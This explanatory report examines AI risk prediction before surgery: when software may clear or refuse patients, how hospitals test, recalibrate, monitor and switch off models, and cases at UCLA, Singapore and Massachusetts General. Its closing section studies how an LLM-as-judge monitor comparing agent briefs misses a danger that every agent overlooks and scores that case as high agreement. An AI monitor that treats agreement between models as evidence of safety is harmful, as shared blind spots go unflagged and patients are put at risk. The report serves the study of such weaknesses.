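| Reason | Would better AI weaken it? |
|---|---|
| Clinicians notice risks that scores omit | Yes, as models gain access to more of the relevant facts |
| Results depend on the surgeon and hospital | Yes, if models include their past results |
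| Examination and conversation reveal new facts | Partly: software can interview patients, but someone must still examine them |
| Clinicians can change the plan | Partly: language models can already suggest alternatives |
| The patient's own values should guide the choice | No |
| Somebody must answer for the decision | No, though new laws could change who answers |

Peterson and Pilkington have already proposed what the second row describes. They would expand risk tools to include the surgeon's and the hospital's complication rates, and they imagine a system that eventually matches each patient with a suitable surgeon. Such a tool would contain more information about a surgeon's results than most surgeons have, and it would remove one of the better arguments for relying on a surgeon's private sense of his own ability.

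The last two rows, on the patient's values and accountability, need some qualification. The patient's values should guide the choice, but this is not strictly a reason to prefer a doctor to a machine, since doctors can misjudge what patients want. Software that asked Mrs Reid about her priorities might do better than a surgeon in a hurry. But better prediction cannot make it legitimate to make a value judgement on her behalf. A more accurate model also gives a refused patient fewer reasons to complain, but he still needs someone to complain to. A government could provide someone, for instance by making a hospital's chief executive legally responsible for what its software decides. The argument for a *clinician* would then rest mainly on competence, and it would weaken as the software improved.

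### Evidence for clearing low-risk patients

Software that clears low-risk patients should be compared with the present system of questionnaires, guidelines and nurses, which also makes mistakes. The evidence would have to show that patients do no worse under the software, that it refers unusual or incomplete cases to a person, and that its errors do not fall mainly on one group.

Deaths are too rare to be a convenient trial outcome. In SNAP-2, 28 of the 14,654 patients in ASA class I or II died within 30 days, or about 0.19%. A randomised trial would need about 12,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Patients who go home the same day probably have an even lower risk of death, so a trial limited to them would have to be larger.

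A more practical measure is how often the anaesthetist on the day finds a serious problem that the assessment should have caught. Hospitals could measure this without extra risk to patients by running the software silently, as the PEACH team did. If it cleared 3,000 consecutive patients and nobody found such a problem, the true rate would probably be below about 1 in 1,000. This comes from a standard rule of thumb, which divides three by the number of patients to get the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. A randomised trial would still be needed afterwards, because staff may look less carefully once they know the software has cleared someone.

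Existing results do not meet this standard. The Leeds model's developers came close to the right test by counting deaths among the patients it would have called low-risk. Adding up their figures gives 70 deaths after 12,273 such operations (0.6%), compared with 33 after the 11,169 operations where the anaesthetist chose class I or II (0.3%). Patients in the model's low-risk group therefore died about twice as often as those in the anaesthetists' group. The comparison puts the model at a disadvantage, since it had little more than a list of medicines, while the anaesthetists could examine the patient. Its developers also meant it to select patients for a shorter assessment, not to clear them for surgery. But the difference shows that even a brief look at the patient may still add a lot to a risk assessment.

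### Why refusing surgery is different

If software wrongly clears a patient, an anaesthetist still sees her before the operation and may notice the mistake, but a patient it wrongly refuses may see nobody who could correct it. Wrong refusals are also harder to count, because nobody can observe how refused patients would have fared in surgery. To measure that directly, researchers would have to randomly assign patients to surgery or no surgery, which is acceptable only when doctors do not know which is better.

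Clearance also leaves the patient free to decline the operation, but refusal takes the choice away from her, and somebody has to justify that. Leivaditis and colleagues make this argument about organ transplants. A model may correctly estimate that one patient is less likely to survive than another, but deciding that he should go without a heart also requires a view about how much benefit is enough and who should have priority when organs are scarce. If a developer builds that view into a cut-off, patients and doctors will find it hard to see, let alone dispute. A small error in a model's accuracy for one group can also become a large inequality in who gets treatment, which Leivaditis and colleagues call "allocation amplification".

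This suggests letting software approve patients for surgery or refer them to a clinician, but never refuse them. The pathologists wanted something similar for unusual cases, and Utah's prescription software already works this way, either renewing a drug or passing the request to a doctor. Such software could still delay patients by referring too many of them, but those patients would still reach a clinician who could approve them.

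By the same reasoning, AI can also be useful when clinicians themselves refuse a patient surgery. Surgeons sometimes turn patients down too readily, and Peterson and Pilkington cite a large review that found surgeons generally overestimate the risk of death. If a surgeon turned Mr Shaw down as too frail but a well-tested model put his risk at only 3%, Mr Shaw would have good reason to ask for a second opinion.

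## What safeguards make AI assistance before surgery safer?

A hospital can catch many of a tool's faults before they affect patients. It can test the tool on its own patients without showing clinicians the scores, correct the predicted risks, and set a threshold that flags no more patients than staff have time to act on. Harm from how people use the tool is harder to prevent. Hospitals have tried safeguards such as having a small team read the scores, but there is little evidence yet that these improve patients' outcomes.

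### From purchase to withdrawal

Suppose Mrs Hall's hospital buys a model that predicts death within 30 days of planned surgery. The hospital can catch a different failure at each step of adopting the model.

| Step | Failure it can catch | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Define the intended use | Staff use the estimate for a decision it cannot support | How often staff use it for an excluded purpose |
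| Test silently | Data are missing or late, or the model ranks local patients badly | Share of patients with a result in time; AUROC |
| Recalibrate | Percentages are too high or too low | Predicted and actual deaths, overall and by group |
| Set thresholds | Staff get more warnings than they can handle, or too few | Warnings per week; deaths among unflagged patients |
| Train users | Staff follow wrong advice or ignore right advice | Accuracy on practice cases with planted errors |
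| Go live | Nobody reads the warnings, or they change nothing | Share of warnings read; share that change care |
| Monitor | Patients, records or treatments change | Calibration, overrides and outcomes over time |
| Withdraw | A faulty tool stays in use | Time from the agreed trigger to switching it off |

Few hospitals have published results from the later steps. *Application of AI Models for Preventing Surgical Complications* (Mevik, Woldaregay and colleagues, February 2026) reviewed studies published up to January 2025 and found only 19 that had tested a prediction model prospectively. Eleven of those tested the same tool, which warns of low blood pressure during surgery. Only a few of the models were in routine use, and large studies of what happened after adoption were lacking.

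The hospital has to state the intended use specifically enough to check, such as "to choose which patients an anaesthetist sees early" rather than "to support decisions", which could cover almost anything. It should also list excluded uses, such as emergencies and decisions to refuse surgery, and check patients' records for any such use.

A silent test like PEACH's, in which staff decide without seeing the software's results, also shows whether those results arrive in time to be useful. At UCLA, where the live system refreshed patients' clinical data every six hours, Wingert and colleagues found that results reached the medical record an average of 16.4 hours before the operation. That might be enough time to find a critical care bed, but not to treat anaemia.

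A silent test also needs enough patients to distinguish prediction errors from chance. If 20 of 2,000 patients die, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number of deaths is about 12 to 31. If the model had predicted 40 deaths, its estimates would almost certainly be too high, but if it had predicted 28, the difference could be due to chance.

If the estimates are too high, the hospital can recalibrate the model:

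*z*′ = *a* + *b* × *z*

Here *z* is the model's original score before it is converted to a probability, as in SORT. Changing *a* moves every patient's predicted risk up or down, and setting *b* below 1 narrows the differences between patients. To reduce 40 predicted deaths to about 20, the hospital could leave *b* at 1 and set *a* to −0.69, which halves every patient's predicted odds of death. An estimate of 3.2%, like Mrs Hall's from SORT, would fall to 1.6%. An estimate of 8.0% would fall to 4.2%, below the usual 5% threshold for considering critical care, so recalibration can change who gets a bed.

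The threshold for a warning depends on how many patients staff can review and the benefit of finding them. Wingert and colleagues chose theirs partly because it gave clinicians a manageable number of patients each day. This is sensible because warnings don't help if nobody reads them, but the hospital then needs to count the deaths among patients who scored below the threshold. If there are too many, it needs more reviewers or a better model.

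Training should include practice cases in which the software is wrong, because even doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI followed errors planted in its output. It should also include surprising warnings that are correct, because staff might otherwise learn to distrust everything the model produces.

A hospital should measure how much staff use a risk prediction tool as soon as it goes live, as UCLA's experience shows. About ten anaesthetists there took turns reviewing the list of high-risk patients, but only on weekdays between 7 a.m. and 5 p.m. In a voluntary survey with a 9.4% response rate, respondents reported evaluating 260 cases and doing something extra in 35, such as ordering a test or recommending a particular anaesthetic. Deaths did not clearly change, but with so little recorded action, it is unclear whether the warnings could have helped if staff had acted on more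 of them.

### Monitoring and switching off

Deaths are too rare to reveal a problem quickly. Suppose a well-calibrated model predicts ten deaths among its patients each quarter. By chance, about one in seven quarters would have 14 or more. The same proportional excess over a year, 56 or more deaths against a predicted 40, would happen by chance only about one time in 100. A hospital therefore needs to add up its results over time and watch for earlier signs, such as a rise in missing blood results or in how often clinicians override the model.

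A change in the number of warnings needs investigating, but it doesn't always mean the model has failed. At UCLA, the share of inpatients above the threshold rose between 2013 and 2025. Anaesthetists also put 16.3% of patients in ASA class IV while the model was live, up from 9.9% beforehand, so the patients had probably become sicker.

Comparing patients whose care changed with those whose care did not can also mislead. UCLA patients for whom clinicians reported doing something extra had more complications than the others. The extra care is unlikely to be the cause, since clinicians would do more for the sickest patients. Wingert and colleagues also warn against drawing conclusions from such small groups.

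Before a hospital starts using the model, it should decide what would make it switch the model off, who can do so, and how staff will assess patients without it. It also needs to record each patient's result and which version of the software produced it. If the hospital later discovered an error like PEACH's wrong advice about empagliflozin, it could then find the patients affected and contact those still waiting for surgery.

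### Singapore's limit on overrides

Singapore General Hospital's CARES-ML predicts death within 30 days and the need for intensive care. The Straits Times reported in June 2023 that the hospital limited how far doctors could change the risk level, but did not specify the limit.

A later account from the hospital, *AI ups accuracy in calculating surgical risks* (Goh, December 2023), does not mention the limit. It describes a two-stage process in which an anaesthetist and a surgeon assess the patient about ten days before surgery, and staff enter the latest results just before the operation. Doctors can then adjust the score up or down, and they make the final risk assessment. The hospital may have dropped the limit, or Goh may have left it out. It is unclear what rule applies in 2026.

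The accounts also conflict about how widely the hospital used the tool. The Straits Times and Goh reported that the hospital used it for all surgery. But in a press release from the same June, *SGH deploys prediction-based AI tool to better assess patient’s surgery risk* (2023), Singapore General Hospital wrote only that the tool "may in future" assist with the assessment.

There is a case for limiting doctors' overrides of the AI's risk rating. Grove and Meehl argued that experts tend to depart from formulas too often, and a limit could stop a tired doctor from moving a frail patient from high risk to low. The rating affects care in Singapore, where, according to Goh, low-risk patients can typically proceed to surgery and staff look for treatable problems in patients in the three higher-risk groups.

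However, a limit also blocks the largest corrections, including those based on decisive information the model had no access to, such as a heart failure diagnosis recorded only at another hospital.

Such a limit also weakens the argument for holding the doctor responsible. Hairil Rizal, the anaesthetist who leads the project, told The Straits Times that doctors remained responsible for patients' outcomes because they determined the risk level and the necessary care. But when the limit stops a doctor from choosing the risk level they think is right, the hospital has determined that level.

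A fairer rule would let a doctor raise the risk level without limit, but require a second senior clinician to agree before anyone lowered it by more than a set amount. The record would show the model's risk level, the doctor's level and the final level. If the hospital still imposed a limit, it should be accountable for cases where the limit determined the final level.

A randomised trial should show whether CARES-ML helps patients. Ong, Abdullah and colleagues (2024), in *Protocol for the impact of machine learning-based clinician decision support algorithims*, plan to enrol 9,200 people having elective surgery and show clinicians the risk level for half of them. According to the trial's registry entry, reproduced in Syfrah (2023), the assessment form will also display advice for those patients, and the researchers will measure how often staff adopt it.

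The researchers expect clinicians' greater awareness of risk to reduce deaths within a year by 30%, which is an ambitious target. By a standard calculation, a trial of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a reduction that large if about 3.1% of patients in the comparison group die. If fewer die, or the benefit is smaller, the trial could easily miss the effect. Goh reported that the hospital expected findings by 2026, but the registry entry, last updated in April 2023, lists July 2027 as the completion date for the main measurements.

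The intensive care predictions need especially careful monitoring because the hospital hopes to use CARES-ML to help decide who should get an intensive care bed. If staff book beds for patients the model flags, more of those patients will go to intensive care, and the model will seem more accurate whether or not they needed intensive care. It would be better to check what happened to them there, such as whether they needed a ventilator.

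### One team reads the scores

Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston uses the FLEX Score, a model that predicts death, readmission, length of stay and discharge to somewhere other than home. One surgeon, who knows the model's strengths and limits, reviews the results for the whole gastrointestinal surgery department with help from a research assistant. Most of the hospital's surgeons never use the software.

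The software scores every patient booked for surgery in the next 30 days and lists the diagnoses and past operations that contributed most to a high score. The assistant reads the patients' notes, starting with those at highest risk, and looks for things the software may not fully capture, such as frailty or difficult circumstances at home. After reading the assistant's summary, the surgeon decides whether to refer the patient to a clinic where specialists in geriatrics, anaesthesia, nutrition and physical therapy prepare older patients for surgery.

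The hospital began with four colorectal surgeons and two months later expanded to a department of more than 30. Between May and August 2025, the same two people screened more than 2,200 planned operations. Each week the software narrowed a list of over 100 patients to about ten for review.

This avoids several of UCLA's problems. The warnings arrive weeks before surgery, a named person reads them, and there is something useful to offer the patient. Training two people is also easier than training 30, and those two see enough cases to notice if the model keeps making the same mistake.

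But anything the reviewing surgeon tends to miss will affect the whole department, and the programme depends on that surgeon being available. The treating surgeons, who know the patients better, may also not recognise when a referral is based on a bad prediction. The hospital's team reported that the programme caused no scheduling delays or extra work for surgeons, but did not report how many patients the programme referred or whether those patients had fewer complications.

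Reviewing the top ten also doesn't show which patients the model missed among the rest. A second surgeon could read the notes of five randomly chosen unflagged patients each week. If none of the 85 patients checked over 17 weeks should have gone to the clinic, the true rate of missed patients among the unflagged would probably be below 3.5%. That could still mean about four missed patients a week, so the checks would have to continue for longer.

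### Designing the moment of decision

Hospitals can also change how the software presents its result and what staff must do with it. The evidence for these designs in surgery is thin.

| Design | What hospitals or researchers have done |
|---|---|
| The clinician records a judgement before seeing the AI's | Used in PEACH's silent test to keep the comparison fair |
| The AI can escalate a patient but not clear or refuse one | The FLEX Score programme works much like this, with no outcome results yet |
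| The display shows missing data and uncertainty | ORACLE's designers left out confidence intervals after asking clinicians |
| The clinician gives a reason for an override | Proposed; AIDPRO-CRC records overrides but has no results yet |
| The hospital audits patients who did not have surgery | British auditors do this for some emergencies, without AI |

If clinicians record their own risk estimate before seeing the model's, the hospital can check how the model affects their judgement. Suppose Mrs Hall's anaesthetist puts her risk at 5.1–10%, then lowers his estimate after seeing the model's figure of 2%. If she has a serious complication, the hospital can see that the software may have led him to dismiss a valid concern. Across many patients, it can count how often the software corrected a mistake and how often it caused one. Without the first estimate, the hospital could not tell whether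 a clinician who agreed with the model had reached the same figure independently or copied it.

The extra step takes time, and a busy clinician may enter a careless guess. Some clinicians may also defend an estimate too strongly once they have written it down. A hospital could use the two-stage record for every high-risk patient and for a random sample of the others.

The AI can be limited to escalating care, so that a high score can lead to an earlier appointment or a senior review but a low score changes nothing. This restriction saves less time than letting the software clear low-risk patients, but it makes sense until a long silent test has shown that the software can clear patients safely.

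The design can fail if staff start to treat the absence of a warning as reassurance. A nurse who would once have asked an anaesthetist to see Mrs Hall might not do so because the software had not flagged her. The software would then be clearing patients in practice, even if hospital policy said otherwise. The hospital could detect this by checking whether clinicians still order reviews as often as before for unflagged patients with serious illnesses.

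A display can show gaps in the record with a plain line such as "no heart scan in the past year", and show how much a doubtful entry matters. For example, seeing SORT's results for both ASA class III and class IV would remind Mrs Hall's anaesthetist to choose the class carefully. This might be easier to use than a confidence interval, but it would need testing with clinicians. If an essential item is missing, ordinary software should withhold the estimate. It would be unwise to leave that to a language model, because the models in the ASA studies almost never asked for more information.

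Hospitals can learn more from overrides if clinicians give a reason for rejecting the model's result. If several anaesthetists wrote that the model had counted an old diagnosis as current, for example, that would suggest a fault in the data. But if accepting a result takes one click and rejecting it requires a written paragraph, busy clinicians have an incentive to accept. A short menu of reasons with an optional comment would reduce that incentive, and the hospital could sometimes ask for a reason when clinicians agree with the model. A low override rate is a poor target because it would also reward staff for accepting wrong results.

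The last safeguard, following patients who did not have surgery, is the main way to look for false refusals. At UCLA, the system sent high-risk results for 3,858 booked cases, but only 2,346 of them went on to surgery. The other 1,512 (39%) included cancelled and deferred cases. Some of these patients may have had their operation later, and there is no sign that the model caused the cancellations, but a safety check limited to completed operations would leave out all of these cases.

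For each patient refused or postponed, the hospital should record the model's result, the clinician's first judgement, who made the decision and why. It should later check whether the patient eventually had surgery and whether they were alive after 90 days and a year. A second surgeon could also review a random sample of refusals without seeing the model's score. If that surgeon would have operated on many of the patients with high scores, clinicians may have been treating the score as a veto.

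### When two models miss the same danger

Some developers propose using language models to check each other, since clinicians do not have time to read everything the models write. In *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges*, Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) built a demonstration of this for preoperative assessment, using several "agents", which are language models instructed to play particular roles.

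A surgeon agent suggests an operation. An anaesthetist agent reads the patient's record, writes a brief on the risks and chooses which specialist agents to consult, such as a cardiologist or a lung specialist. Each specialist agent writes its own brief, and a judge compares it with the anaesthetist agent's. The judge scores their agreement out of 100, and 90 or more counts as high.

Their main example is bleomycin, a cancer drug that can leave the lungs sensitive to high levels of oxygen for years, perhaps for life. In these patients, the extra oxygen that anaesthetists routinely give during a general anaesthetic can cause severe and sometimes fatal lung scarring. Hospitals used to put a warning sticker on the front of the paper notes, but in an electronic record the warning may be one flag among many.

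Suppose Mrs Hall had bleomycin for another cancer 20 years ago. The weights in the table and the limits for missing a critical danger come from the demonstration, but the marks for each part are invented. The lung specialist agent lists ten risks if it finds the bleomycin and nine if it does not.

| Part of the score | Weight | Only the specialist agent finds it | Neither agent finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
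| Specialist's risks also in the anaesthetist's brief | 30 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Critical dangers included | 30 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Correct and specific | 20 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Same priorities | 10 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Same actions | 10 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Total | 100 | 75, reduced to 69 | 96 |

The judge can compare only what the two agents wrote, so it cannot detect a danger that both missed. When only one agent finds the danger, the agreement score drops to 69 and the system flags the case for human review. When neither finds it, the score is 96, even though this case is more dangerous.

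Agreement between the agents would be stronger evidence if they made their mistakes independently. If each agent missed 100 of 1,000 patients with a hidden danger, and the misses were unrelated, both would miss only about ten of the same patients. But if the warnings for 80 of these patients were in scanned letters that neither agent could read, both would miss at least those 80.

The agents in the demonstration can easily share mistakes because they all work from the same record. The anaesthetist agent also chooses which specialist agents to consult, so if it finds no sign of a lung problem, it may never consult the lung specialist agent.

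Clegg and colleagues also question what the judge's score means. The judge's instructions were to "penalise" inaccurate statements, but they didn't specify by how much. It might mark down a brief for mentioning low oxygen without the exact figure, even though the anaesthetist would know what to do. The agents had to copy supporting passages from the record, which can help a reader check the risks listed in a brief but not find those left out. Checking could still be slow, because the passages were hard to match to the briefs.

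The researchers explain a weakness in the method but not how common it is, because they did not measure how often their agents or judge made mistakes. They recommend using ordinary program code for calculations and giving the judge precise, traceable criteria. A hospital could also plant known dangers in test records and count how often every agent misses them.

For a danger such as bleomycin, a different kind of check would add more than a second language model reading the same notes. Ordinary software could search prescription records for the drug's name, and a nurse could ask Mrs Hall whether she had ever had chemotherapy, which might reveal the treatment even if the record did not mention it.
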